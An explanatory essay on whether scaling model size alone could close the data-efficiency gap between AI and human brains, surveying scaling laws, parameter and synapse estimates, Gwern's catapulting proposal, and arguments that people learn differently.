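# Can larger models alone close the efficiency gap between artificial and biological intelligence?

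## The efficiency gap and what scaling size alone means

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People are far more sample-efficient than the artificial neural networks behind current AI. Children learn to talk from the speech around them and teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while AI systems need vastly more text and driving to reach a comparable level. One proposed explanation is size. The human brain has more synapses, the adjustable connections between nerve cells, than any known AI model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that do a loosely similar job in an artificial network. Larger networks also learn more from each example. If those two facts account for the gap, developers could close it by building bigger networks and changing nothing else.

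In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that someone who takes in about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The human figure leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and people disagree about how much that matters.

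### Data, computation and energy

"Efficiency" can refer to data, computation or energy, and people comparing brains with AI often switch between these meanings. Sample efficiency concerns only the amount of data a learner needs. Computational efficiency concerns the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and energy efficiency concerns the power those operations require, which is about 20 watts for a brain.

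Making a model larger does not improve every kind of efficiency at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A network with ten times the parameters therefore needs ten times the computation per token and, on the same hardware, roughly ten times the energy. It would have to reach the same performance on a tenth of the text to use no more energy overall, so enlarging a model is an odd way to reduce its energy use. But size is at least a coherent explanation of why brains need so little data, which is why the dispute centres on data.

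Developers also have a practical reason to use more computation if it lets them train on less data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the computation spent on training with it grows fourfold. Saving data would probably require extra computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post that examines the possible causes one by one, concludes that most mechanisms likely to narrow the gap would take more computation than frontier systems use now.

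### The vocabulary in one small experiment

Kim and colleagues at Stanford deliberately limited their experiments to 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount that happens to match Patel's figure for a childhood. Their work illustrates most of the necessary terms.

A typical model in the study has 300 million parameters, which start out as random numbers. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across the whole text.

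Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0, and one that gives it 1 in 30 has a loss of about 3.4. When loss falls by 0.1, the probability of the right token is multiplied by roughly 1.1.

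Kim and colleagues allowed no text beyond the 200 million tokens, so they trained the network on the same text repeatedly. Each full pass is called an epoch. Loss on unseen text fell at first, but after too many epochs it began to rise because the network was overfitting, which means it was memorising particular passages at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. Measures against overfitting are called regularisation. The most important one here is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each update, so that a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps it large.

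The Stanford group then enlarged the network while keeping the text the same. They first used standard settings, adjusting only the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each training update) for each model. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned weight decay, they found that the larger models needed about thirty times the usual amount. With that change, the loss fell with each increase in size. These are small models trained on very little text, but the result complicates any simple answer about size, because weight decay determined whether larger models did better on the same data.

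### From Kaplan to Chinchilla to overtraining

The claim that larger models need less data goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. They trained transformers, the network design that nearly all language models use, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens and fewer updates than the smaller ones.

That observation comes from models that had plenty of text. A standard run processed about 130 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the corpus, and all but the largest models showed no sign of overfitting. When Kaplan and colleagues cut the text down to a small fixed amount, increasing model size eventually stopped helping and the models overfitted. By their fit, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. They add that they had not retuned regularisation for the different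 sizes, which is a serious qualification given the Stanford result.

The same paper found that a large model needs fewer tokens than a small one to reach the small model's loss, but more tokens to reach the lower loss it is capable of.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using additional computation mainly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories built models roughly this way. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less text.

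Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers normally lower during a run on a schedule that fits its length. The earlier group had used one long schedule throughout and judged shorter runs by readings taken partway along it. Those readings were worse than short runs would have achieved with their own schedules, which skewed the fit towards larger models. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

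To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions across 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. The comparison included only two runs of that scale, but Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other test they tried, and training practice changed after the result.

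None of this refutes the older observation about sample efficiency. Gopher did worse than Chinchilla, but it saw less than a quarter as much text, because the experiment held computation fixed and a larger model then has to train on less data. A fair test of whether size saves data would have trained both models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, using four times as much computation for the larger one. In the discussion under his essay *Scaling Hypothesis 2* (2026), Gwern makes the related complaint that the Chinchilla rule describes only the best use of computation, so it is a poor guide to what a learner short of data could do. That is a fair criticism of the 20-to-1 ratio, but the formula behind the ratio does make a prediction about data, though how far to trust it is a separate question.

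Developers have since moved well past 20 tokens per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, lists ratios for Meta's small Llama models of about 143 in the first generation, 286 in the second and 1,875 in the third, whose 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Researchers call such models overtrained, but developers train them this way deliberately to save money. They pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and a small model is cheaper to run.

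Sardana and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the trade-off between model size and training data for particular cases. If a model will process 200 billion tokens for its users over its lifetime, then by their formula a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one of 5.4 billion trained on 367 billion. The smaller model needs 2.6 per cent less computation in total, while the larger one, with about 30 per cent more parameters, needs a quarter less training text. Heavier use strengthens the case for small models, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that sampling many answers to one question does too.

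The size of the largest recent models can be counted in two ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, which routes each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla figure, but about 670 per active parameter. Neither ratio is strictly comparable with that figure, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to networks that use every parameter for every token. Comparisons between the size of a frontier model and a brain therefore need to specify total or active parameters.

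The ratios also vary a good deal between models of this kind. Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the AI developer Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. It was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is about 47 tokens per parameter and 1,000 per active parameter.

### Size alone

Scaling up usually means more of everything, but scaling size alone means adding parameters while keeping the data, architecture, training objective and training method unchanged. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens processed, so a developer given ten times the computation could use it in the following ways.

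| Use of ten times the computation | Parameters | Distinct text | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice of Kaplan and colleagues | × 5.5 | × 1.8 | unchanged |
| Advice of Hoffmann and colleagues | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | unchanged |
| Size alone | × 10 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Repetition alone | unchanged | unchanged | × 10 |

Scaling model size, training data and compute together produces better models that use more data. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. Scaling this way to a brain-sized network would leave AI further from a child's 200 million tokens than today's models are. AI's steady improvement under this kind of scaling is therefore not evidence that size closes the data gap, though people sometimes cite it as such.

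Spending more computation on the same text can reduce the amount of data needed without increasing model size. The simplest way is to repeat the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Another way is to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. If a method of this sort turned out to explain human learning, that would not support the claim that larger models alone can close the efficiency gap.

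Real comparisons seldom isolate the effect of size perfectly. DeepSeek's report comes fairly close because it includes a smaller model, with 284 billion parameters, trained on almost the same amount of text (32 trillion tokens). The smaller model did worse on tests of knowledge, which the company attributes to its size, but about as well on reasoning when allowed to work through each problem for longer. This shows some benefit from size when data is nearly constant, but it doesn't show how much more text the smaller model would have needed to catch up, which is what sample efficiency measures.

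Weight decay is harder to classify. Under a strict definition of scaling size alone, increasing it thirtyfold counts as a change of method, and with the customary settings the Stanford group's largest model did worse than a smaller one. But weight decay is a single number, and a developer who built a far larger network would surely adjust it. The strict definition therefore makes size look less useful than it would be to a competent developer, while a looser one counts some of the benefit of better training as a benefit of size. Results can be compared only when it is clear which definition was used.

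### Three views of the gap

Gwern's essay argues most boldly that brains manage on little data because they are enormous, with far more adjustable connections than their experience would seem to require. Patel holds that people learn in a way current models do not, so adding parameters could never close the gap. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons between a person, who has evolution's help and years of experience, and a network that starts from random numbers. These views are compatible, and the same post also attributes part of the gap to the brain's size and suggests that brains probably use a form of learning that language models still lack.

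## The case that brains need little data because they are large

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach any given loss after training on fewer tokens. The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while outside estimates put the largest AI models at 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than those models and, by the same trend, should need less data.

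Supporters also argue from evolution. An animal can experience only so much in a lifetime, but its species can evolve a brain with more synapses if it can find the food to fuel it. Natural selection would therefore tend to favour huge networks that learn from little data. AI developers had plenty of text but computation was expensive, so they trained smaller networks on far more data.

A brain with 100 trillion synapses has 500,000 synapses for each of Patel's 200 million tokens, while a model that follows the Chinchilla rule has one parameter for every 20 tokens. Language is only part of what a brain learns, but even if every second of a 70-year life counts as one piece of data, the brain has about 45,000 synapses for each piece.

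A brain with 150 trillion synapses is about 94 times larger than DeepSeek-V4, and by adulthood it has encountered about 165,000 times less text. For size alone to explain that difference, each doubling in size would have to cut the data needed by a factor of about six, far more than the fitted scaling laws allow. A supporter can reply that size only needs to explain part of the gap, which is the position of the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

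The post uses self-driving cars as its main example. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software, many human lifetimes' worth, and still have to supervise it. But the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. Tesla and its rival Waymo already train in large learned simulators, so the post concludes that size is probably the main limit. In the comments, its author gives a chance of about 60 per cent that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That agent would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. It might also need extra regularisation and altered copies of its data, so the estimate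 doesn't depend on size alone.

### From GPT-3 to a quadrillion parameters

People were making this comparison by 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant estimated that a person reads about 300 million tokens in 20 years, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, but that the person also hears speech and watches the world the whole time. Counting that experience, the participant thought the human advantage was mild and might come mainly from having a brain a thousand times larger than GPT-3. Another replied that anyone who counts the extra experience must also count the extra skills, since people can walk and handle objects as well as read. The first participant answered that nobody had trained a network of human size on data as varied as a person's, so nobody knew how it would do. That was true, but it showed only that researchers had not ruled out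 the explanation based on size.

In the same year Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, emphasised the data more. He suggested that small networks trained on little data learn superficial patterns or memorise, while hard and varied problems force a network to learn in ways that carry over to new tasks and make it far more sample-efficient. A later LessWrong question, *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient*, asked how often a fact has to appear in the training text before GPT-3 knows it. One reply pointed out that GPT-3 needed an enormous amount of text to reach its general level but could then pick up a new text task from very little. The size argument is mainly about the text needed to reach that general level.

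In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) use synapse counts to explain why anyone might need the hardware they propose, which would have a trained network of 10^15 (a quadrillion) parameters permanently built into it. Human brains have about 10^14 synapses, and biological neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones, so they think it is reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence needs 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. They don't claim to know whether future AI will need such large models, and their range spans a factor of a million, so the synapse count gives only a very rough estimate. Their argument also concerns ability rather than data, and a network that needs a quadrillion parameters to match a person might still need far more text than a person does.

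### Estimates of model size

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, so the figure of 5 to 10 trillion comes from outsiders. The LessWrong post uses a rumoured count of 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which gives the brain a fifteenfold advantage in size.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the size of models from their answers to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor university by reasoning, so it must have stored the answer, and storage takes parameters. Li fitted the relation between score and size on open models of known size, then used it to infer the size of closed ones. Li first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion.

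Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code for their post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found two problems with those numbers. The code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. In addition, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems changed the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't believe that figure either, and think such a large change suggests the method is unreliable. Li now reports a 90 per cent interval for closed models, from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

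Estimates from price and speed are no more reliable. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put OpenAI's GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, whereas Li's first results gave 720 billion. Published figures for open models are more reliable. The blogger Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, gives just under 3 trillion parameters for the open model Kimi K3 and guesses that the largest closed models are in the same range. If so, the brain's size advantage is closer to 30 to 50 times. That helps the size argument, because the smaller models are relative to the brain, the more of the efficiency gap size could explain.

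Li's results also show that in a mixture of experts, total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active ones, explaining 67 per cent of the variation in scores against 41 per cent. Benjamin and Lawrence think the difference is partly an artefact, but their own checks support the same conclusion. The total is probably the better number to compare with how much a brain can store.

### Whether a synapse is worth one parameter

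The brain's size is harder to estimate than a model's because nobody knows how many parameters correspond to one synapse. The usual evidence for a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), who found that an artificial network with five to eight layers could closely imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. If one neuron is equivalent to a whole network, counting each synapse as one parameter may badly understate the brain's size.

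But the study didn't test how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network, which might show a similar overhead. Much of what a neuron does may also have no use in thinking. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares it to a transistor, which takes a 22-parameter model to describe physically even though it only has to switch on and off in a computer. The result shows that neurons are complicated, but not that the brain uses all of that complexity to learn.

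Weight sharing lowers the estimate. An image network can apply one small edge detector to every part of a picture, and a transformer applies the same parameters to every token. A brain can't reuse synapses like this, so it needs a separate set of connections for each patch of the visual field. Some of its synapses are therefore duplicates. According to the LessWrong post, the correction is probably small, because the early visual areas hold only a few per cent of the brain's synapses.

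The brain's wiring is also sparse. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and a typical one has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so it connects to fewer than one in a million of the others. In a standard artificial layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next. The brain can store information in which neurons it connects as well as in how strong the connections are, and a count of synapses doesn't capture the choice of connections. Children also have more synapses than adults, so the adult count may understate the size of the network that did most of the learning.

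The comparison also depends on which synapses we count. At 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron, the cortex has 16 trillion. If about a tenth of the cortex handles language, that leaves 1.6 trillion, the same as the number of parameters in DeepSeek-V4. That count is too strict, because people use everything else they know to understand sentences, but the full 16 trillion includes synapses for controlling a body and seeing in three dimensions, which a language model doesn't have to do.

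| What counts as the brain's size | Parameters | Compared with a 10-trillion model | Compared with a 1.5-trillion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas only, 1,000 synapses per neuron | 1.6 trillion | 0.16 times | 1.1 times |
| Whole cortex, 1,000 synapses per neuron | 16 trillion | 1.6 times | 11 times |
| Whole brain, one parameter per synapse | 100 to 150 trillion | 10 to 15 times | 67 to 100 times |
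| Lowest figure from Wright and colleagues | 1,000 trillion | 100 times | 670 times |

The brain's advantage in size ranges from essentially none in the first row to enormous in the last, and the evidence on neurons doesn't rule out either extreme.

Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, raises a puzzle for anyone who counts each synapse as many parameters. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth a hundred parameters or more, GPT-3 is at most a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain, yet it seems to know and do more than that would suggest. Either synapses are worth fewer parameters than people suppose or the brain uses them wastefully. A defender of the size argument can answer that the brain uses its extra synapses to learn from less data rather than to store more facts, so they would look wasteful in an adult.

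### What animals suggest

Gwern points out that animals with larger brains, if anything, tend to learn later, although we might expect them to learn sooner if size made learning efficient. Intelligent animals such as primates, elephants and whales have long childhoods. Some prey animals walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling.

A newborn animal that can walk has had help from evolution and from practice in the womb, where it learns to control its muscles by twitching, so its early walking isn't evidence of fast learning. Large-brained animals may also take longer to learn because they end up knowing more, just as the larger models of Kaplan and colleagues needed more text to reach their own best level. Long childhoods are therefore compatible with the size argument, but they don't support it.

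Small brains are a more direct test. If an animal had fewer synapses than a large model has parameters but still learned new tasks from a handful of examples, that would show that something other than size can reduce the amount of data needed. Gwern's examples include ravens and parrots, the hunting spider *Portia*, and dragonflies. He compares the birds' behaviour with that of chimpanzees, and notes that dragonflies home in on prey with the help of just 16 neurons.

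These cases are weaker evidence against the size argument than they seem. The argument is about learning, but the cases mostly show skill, much of which may have evolved rather than been learned. Brain volume is also a rough guide to a brain's network capacity, which weakens the comparison between birds and apes. The dragonfly's 16 neurons carry the prey's direction to the centres that control its wings, so they are only one part of a larger system.

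One of Gwern's other examples does involve learning. Pandey and colleagues (2023) raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. Gwern lists this among several narrow comparisons in which artificial networks seem to learn from little data about as well as animals or people. If he is right, the chick is no more sample-efficient than the transformer, so there is no advantage for brain size to explain. That fits the size argument, but it also fits the view that much of the gap disappears when both learners get the same experience.

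Among humans, brain volume has only a small effect on intelligence, and children can do well after surgeons remove half of the brain, if the surgery happens early. Defenders of size can explain this by saying that scaling curves are shallow, so halving a network should do little harm, but then doubling one should also help little. A fifteenfold increase in size is only about four doublings, and if one halving does a child so little harm, four doublings shouldn't be enough to make an AI model learn from as little data as a person does.

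### Gwern's catapulting proposal

Gwern argues that the brain's size helps only under an unusual kind of training. He starts from grokking, an effect that OpenAI researchers found in small networks. They trained a network on simple arithmetic problems until it got every one right, but it had only memorised the answers and still failed on new problems. After much more training, it sometimes began to solve the new ones too, probably because weight decay kept shrinking the parameters. Memorising every answer takes large, precise parameters, while a general rule can work with smaller, less precise ones, so the network eventually switched to the rule.

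The word "catapult" comes from a related effect. *Catapult dynamics and phase transitions in quadratic nets* (Meltzer, Chen and Liu, 2025) recounts how Lewkowycz and colleagues discovered in 2020 that wide networks can enter a "catapult phase" when the learning rate exceeds a critical value. The loss rises sharply at first, then drops as the network settles somewhere else.

Gwern thinks that training a language model normally leads to the nearest solution that predicts well, which relies heavily on memorised detail and statistical shortcuts. A solution based on general rules may be much further from where training starts. In his view, a huge network has more smooth paths to that solution, and a high learning rate keeps the network moving along them. As it moves, it forgets most of the particular examples it has seen.

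Gwern's full-scale version would be a dense network, which uses every parameter for every token, with more than 10 trillion and possibly more than 100 trillion parameters. He would make it deep and narrow, because wide networks tend to memorise more. He would train it on about 100 million words, heavily filtered to remove repetition and cover as many different skills as possible. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall, perhaps with strong weight decay. The 100 trillion figure is rough. Networks in grokking experiments are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their task seems to need, and Gwern estimates that models at GPT-4's level have about 1 trillion parameters. He also draws on a theoretical result from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), which suggests that image classifiers must be at least a hundred times larger to resist small, deliberate distortions of their input.

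If brains train like this, several oddities would make sense:

- People know far less than even a weak language model and forget most of their childhood, because the training works against memorisation.
- Tiny changes to an image that fool a neural network have little effect on a person, because people rely less on shortcuts.
- Children develop in spurts and make strange mistakes along the way, much as loss jumps and then falls with each cycle of the learning rate.
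- Sleep may do the job of weight decay. On one theory synapses strengthen during the day and the brain has to go offline to shrink them all together.
- Some savants memorise whole books but struggle with abstraction, as a brain might if it had stopped at the memorising stage.

Gwern built the theory to fit these facts, so they can't be used to test it. He proposes other tests. One is to train small language models on arithmetic with different schedules and score them only on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, where memorised tricks fail. A catapulted model could do worse on average and still count as a success if its results on hard problems improved faster as training scaled up. Researchers could then look inside it for a proper arithmetic algorithm. Another test is to train a small image classifier for a long time with an unusual learning-rate schedule and see whether it becomes harder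 to fool. Gwern says few theories of why networks are so easy to fool predict that it would.

Gwern labels the proposal "unlikely", the fifth of eight grades, from "certain" to "impossible", for how likely an essay is to be right overall. He also gives it the top score for importance, so he is recommending an idea that he thinks probably won't work but would matter a great deal if it did.

Goedecke is sympathetic but mentions some contrary evidence. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train good models on very small datasets, has not produced a leap in generalisation in four years, and neither did an experiment that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were far too small and perhaps trained too briefly. That may be right, but it makes the idea hard to disprove at any affordable scale. A full run would also look like a failure for weeks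 or months, with no sign that it was about to succeed. This makes the arithmetic and image tests valuable, since they could provide evidence against the theory without a network of 100 trillion parameters.

Catapulting does not count as size alone under either definition, because it also changes the learning-rate schedule, the number of passes, the choice of data and probably the shape of the network, which is much more than retuning weight decay. Gwern accepts that so large a model would overfit with standard settings. The image test allows for the possibility that a small network would also gain from the same training. If it did, the training method would explain more of the gain than the number of parameters.

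## The case that people learn in a way current models do not

Patel, Byrnes and others go further than Gwern. They think the main difference is the way people learn, and that size matters much less. Their best evidence concerns marginal efficiency, which is how much data an educated learner needs to learn one more skill.

Any comparison between a child and an untrained network has to allow for the child's head start from evolution. Marginal efficiency mostly avoids that problem because it compares an educated person with a pretrained model. *Learning fast and slow* (Meister, 2022) measures animal learning in the same way. When a child learns a new word, it counts only the step of adding that word, not the general skills the child acquired first. Rats and mice learn to fear a harmless signal after a single seconds-long pairing with an electric shock. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many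 neurons as a person, so learning from one example doesn't always take a large brain. But this kind of learning is a warning system for life-threatening events, so evolution may have supplied most of the ability, as with Gwern's animals.

### Experts and repeated attempts

After pretraining, developers teach a model further skills mainly by training it on demonstrations by human experts and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that both methods take far more data than a person would need.

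Data companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic securities filings or write template market research. By Patel's account, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year from this work. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. So Patel thinks there is still a large gap to explain, even if pretraining only gives models what evolution gave people.

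GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) illustrates Patel's point about reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and a program scores each of them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. Patel says models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

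Suppose a model solves a certain problem one time in a thousand. A group of 16 answers then has only a 1.6 per cent chance of including a success, and the model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of one. If it solves the problem one time in ten, seven attempts are enough. Developers therefore buy demonstrations first, to raise the success rate to a level where reinforcement learning can work. A pass or fail also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, while a student can read the worked solution and find the step that went wrong.

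A larger model might need fewer attempts, because it would probably start with a higher success rate. It would still get only one score for each attempt, so increasing its size could make this kind of learning more efficient without making it more like a student's.

However, Patel's figures show how much data developers use, which may be much more than the minimum. A company with millions of customers has good reason to hire hundreds of experts to cover every variant of a task and remove rare mistakes, while an employer tolerates more mistakes from a new recruit. Measuring marginal efficiency would require giving a person and a model the same few lessons and comparing their progress, and Patel doesn't cite an experiment like that. The thousands of attempts are also mostly computation, since the only new information the model receives is the problem and the scores. A student may go over a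 problem many times in their head too.

Byrnes answers that last point with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still treat the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. People take in very little else while playing chess in their heads, so imagined practice also uses up part of a human lifetime. I think this is a fair objection to leaving imagined games out of comparisons between AI and people, but those games would still be useful to a developer who has little data and plenty of computation.

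Patel also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He infers that data drives most of the progress, because followers can get training data by querying a leading model but can't copy its training tricks that way. This is weaker evidence, because companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods, so the tricks spread too. His robotics example is better. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with a robot.

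### What models may be missing

Byrnes makes a related argument about driving that allows for a teenager's earlier experience. He imagines giving a general learning algorithm that researchers already know the equivalent of 18 years in varied virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours of practice in a real car with very little instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

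People who think larger models are enough can reply that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer, or that the 18 years of training would cost too much. Byrnes rejects both replies but doesn't explain why in that exchange. His argument shows that nobody has a system that learns to drive this way. Nobody has tried a much larger version of an existing system, so the argument can't show that one would fail.

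He gives several reasons for thinking that brains are not just enormous language models:

- **Continual learning.** A person's synapses go on changing throughout life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends.
- **Planning with a world model.** A world model is a learned simulator of an environment. A person can imagine what several actions would lead to and choose between them before trying any. Developers mostly train language models on the results of actual attempts, with no separate simulator to plan in.
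- **No true imitation.** Pretraining makes a network produce the same tokens it has just seen. A child who hears a word receives a sound, not instructions for moving the tongue, and has to work out how to make the sound.
- **Wiring.** The small repeated circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

These are real differences, but some of them may have little to do with sample efficiency. People's lack of true imitation looks more like a disadvantage, since a learner that can copy its teacher's output directly gets more from each example. Large language models may also have world models of some kind, even though nobody trained those separately. Byrnes accepts that the explanation based on size is coherent but rejects it, partly because of neuroscience he chose not to discuss.

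In an interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that the more important product of evolution may have been the brain's loss functions, the built-in signals that determine what counts as success. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the approval of other people could direct a child towards the most useful parts of its experience. The genome is much too small to hold the parameters of a trained network, but it might be able to encode a set of drives.

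Curiosity has helped artificial agents find rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never finds one. DeepMind gave Agent57 an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human benchmark on every game in a common test set of 57 Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. It still needed vastly more play than a person does. If Marblestone is right, larger models alone can't close the gap, because making a model larger doesn't change its training objective. Byrnes has written a great deal about reward functions but seems to think that planning with a world model explains more.

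Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like an extreme version of the first. Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming. Since people learn those efficiently too, he suspects that they have a better learning method than models do. His comparison could also explain why a model can score well on tests after heavy practice and then make elementary mistakes at work, which the number of training tokens would not explain.

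That argument is hard to turn into an estimate. Mathematics is recent, but it may rely on older abilities such as spatial reasoning and language. A larger brain would also help with subjects too new to have shaped human evolution, so brain size could still explain why people learn them quickly.

In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have neglected learning from limited data. Children in the United States hear fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, so a model trained on trillions can't show what a child could learn from 100 million. The model may have seen many examples of a grammatical pattern that children almost never hear, and perhaps linguistics textbooks that explain it. Ranking models only by performance also gives researchers little reason to build models that learn from less data. They want models trained on human-sized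 corpora alongside the largest ones, and they don't ask anyone to stop scaling.

Wilcox and colleagues helped to organise BabyLM, a contest for models trained on no more than 100 million words. In its first year, some of the best entries came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences were grammatical, though the successful training methods were often unlike anything a child could do. The result weakens the broadest version of the case against current models, because ordinary neural networks learned most of this skill from a childhood's worth of words. It leaves open whether they could learn as much about the world or reason as well from the same text.

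### Learning from the prompt

The main reply to this argument is that trained models already learn some things very quickly. A language model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of a codebase it has just been shown. In this process, called in-context learning, the parameters don't change, but the text in the prompt changes how the network processes what comes next.

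On this view, Patel is measuring the wrong thing. Pretraining is the model's education, so a person who reads a manual should be compared with a model that has the manual in its prompt. By that measure, a pretrained model can learn a new skill from one document.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., OpenAI, 2020) compared eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3, all trained on the same amount of text. The larger models gained more from examples in the prompt, which is some of the best evidence that scaling size alone improves marginal efficiency. But the tasks were brief, and the examples had no effect after the prompt ended.

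Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a language model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. To add knowledge permanently, developers generally retrain the model on both the new material and what it already knew. A person who can drive, by contrast, can learn parallel parking without retaking the whole driving course.

The second part is that in-context learning may not be able to build deep skill. Byrnes defends this claim with a thought experiment in the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines developers removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asking difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, while a person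 with the same books could succeed after weeks or months of study.

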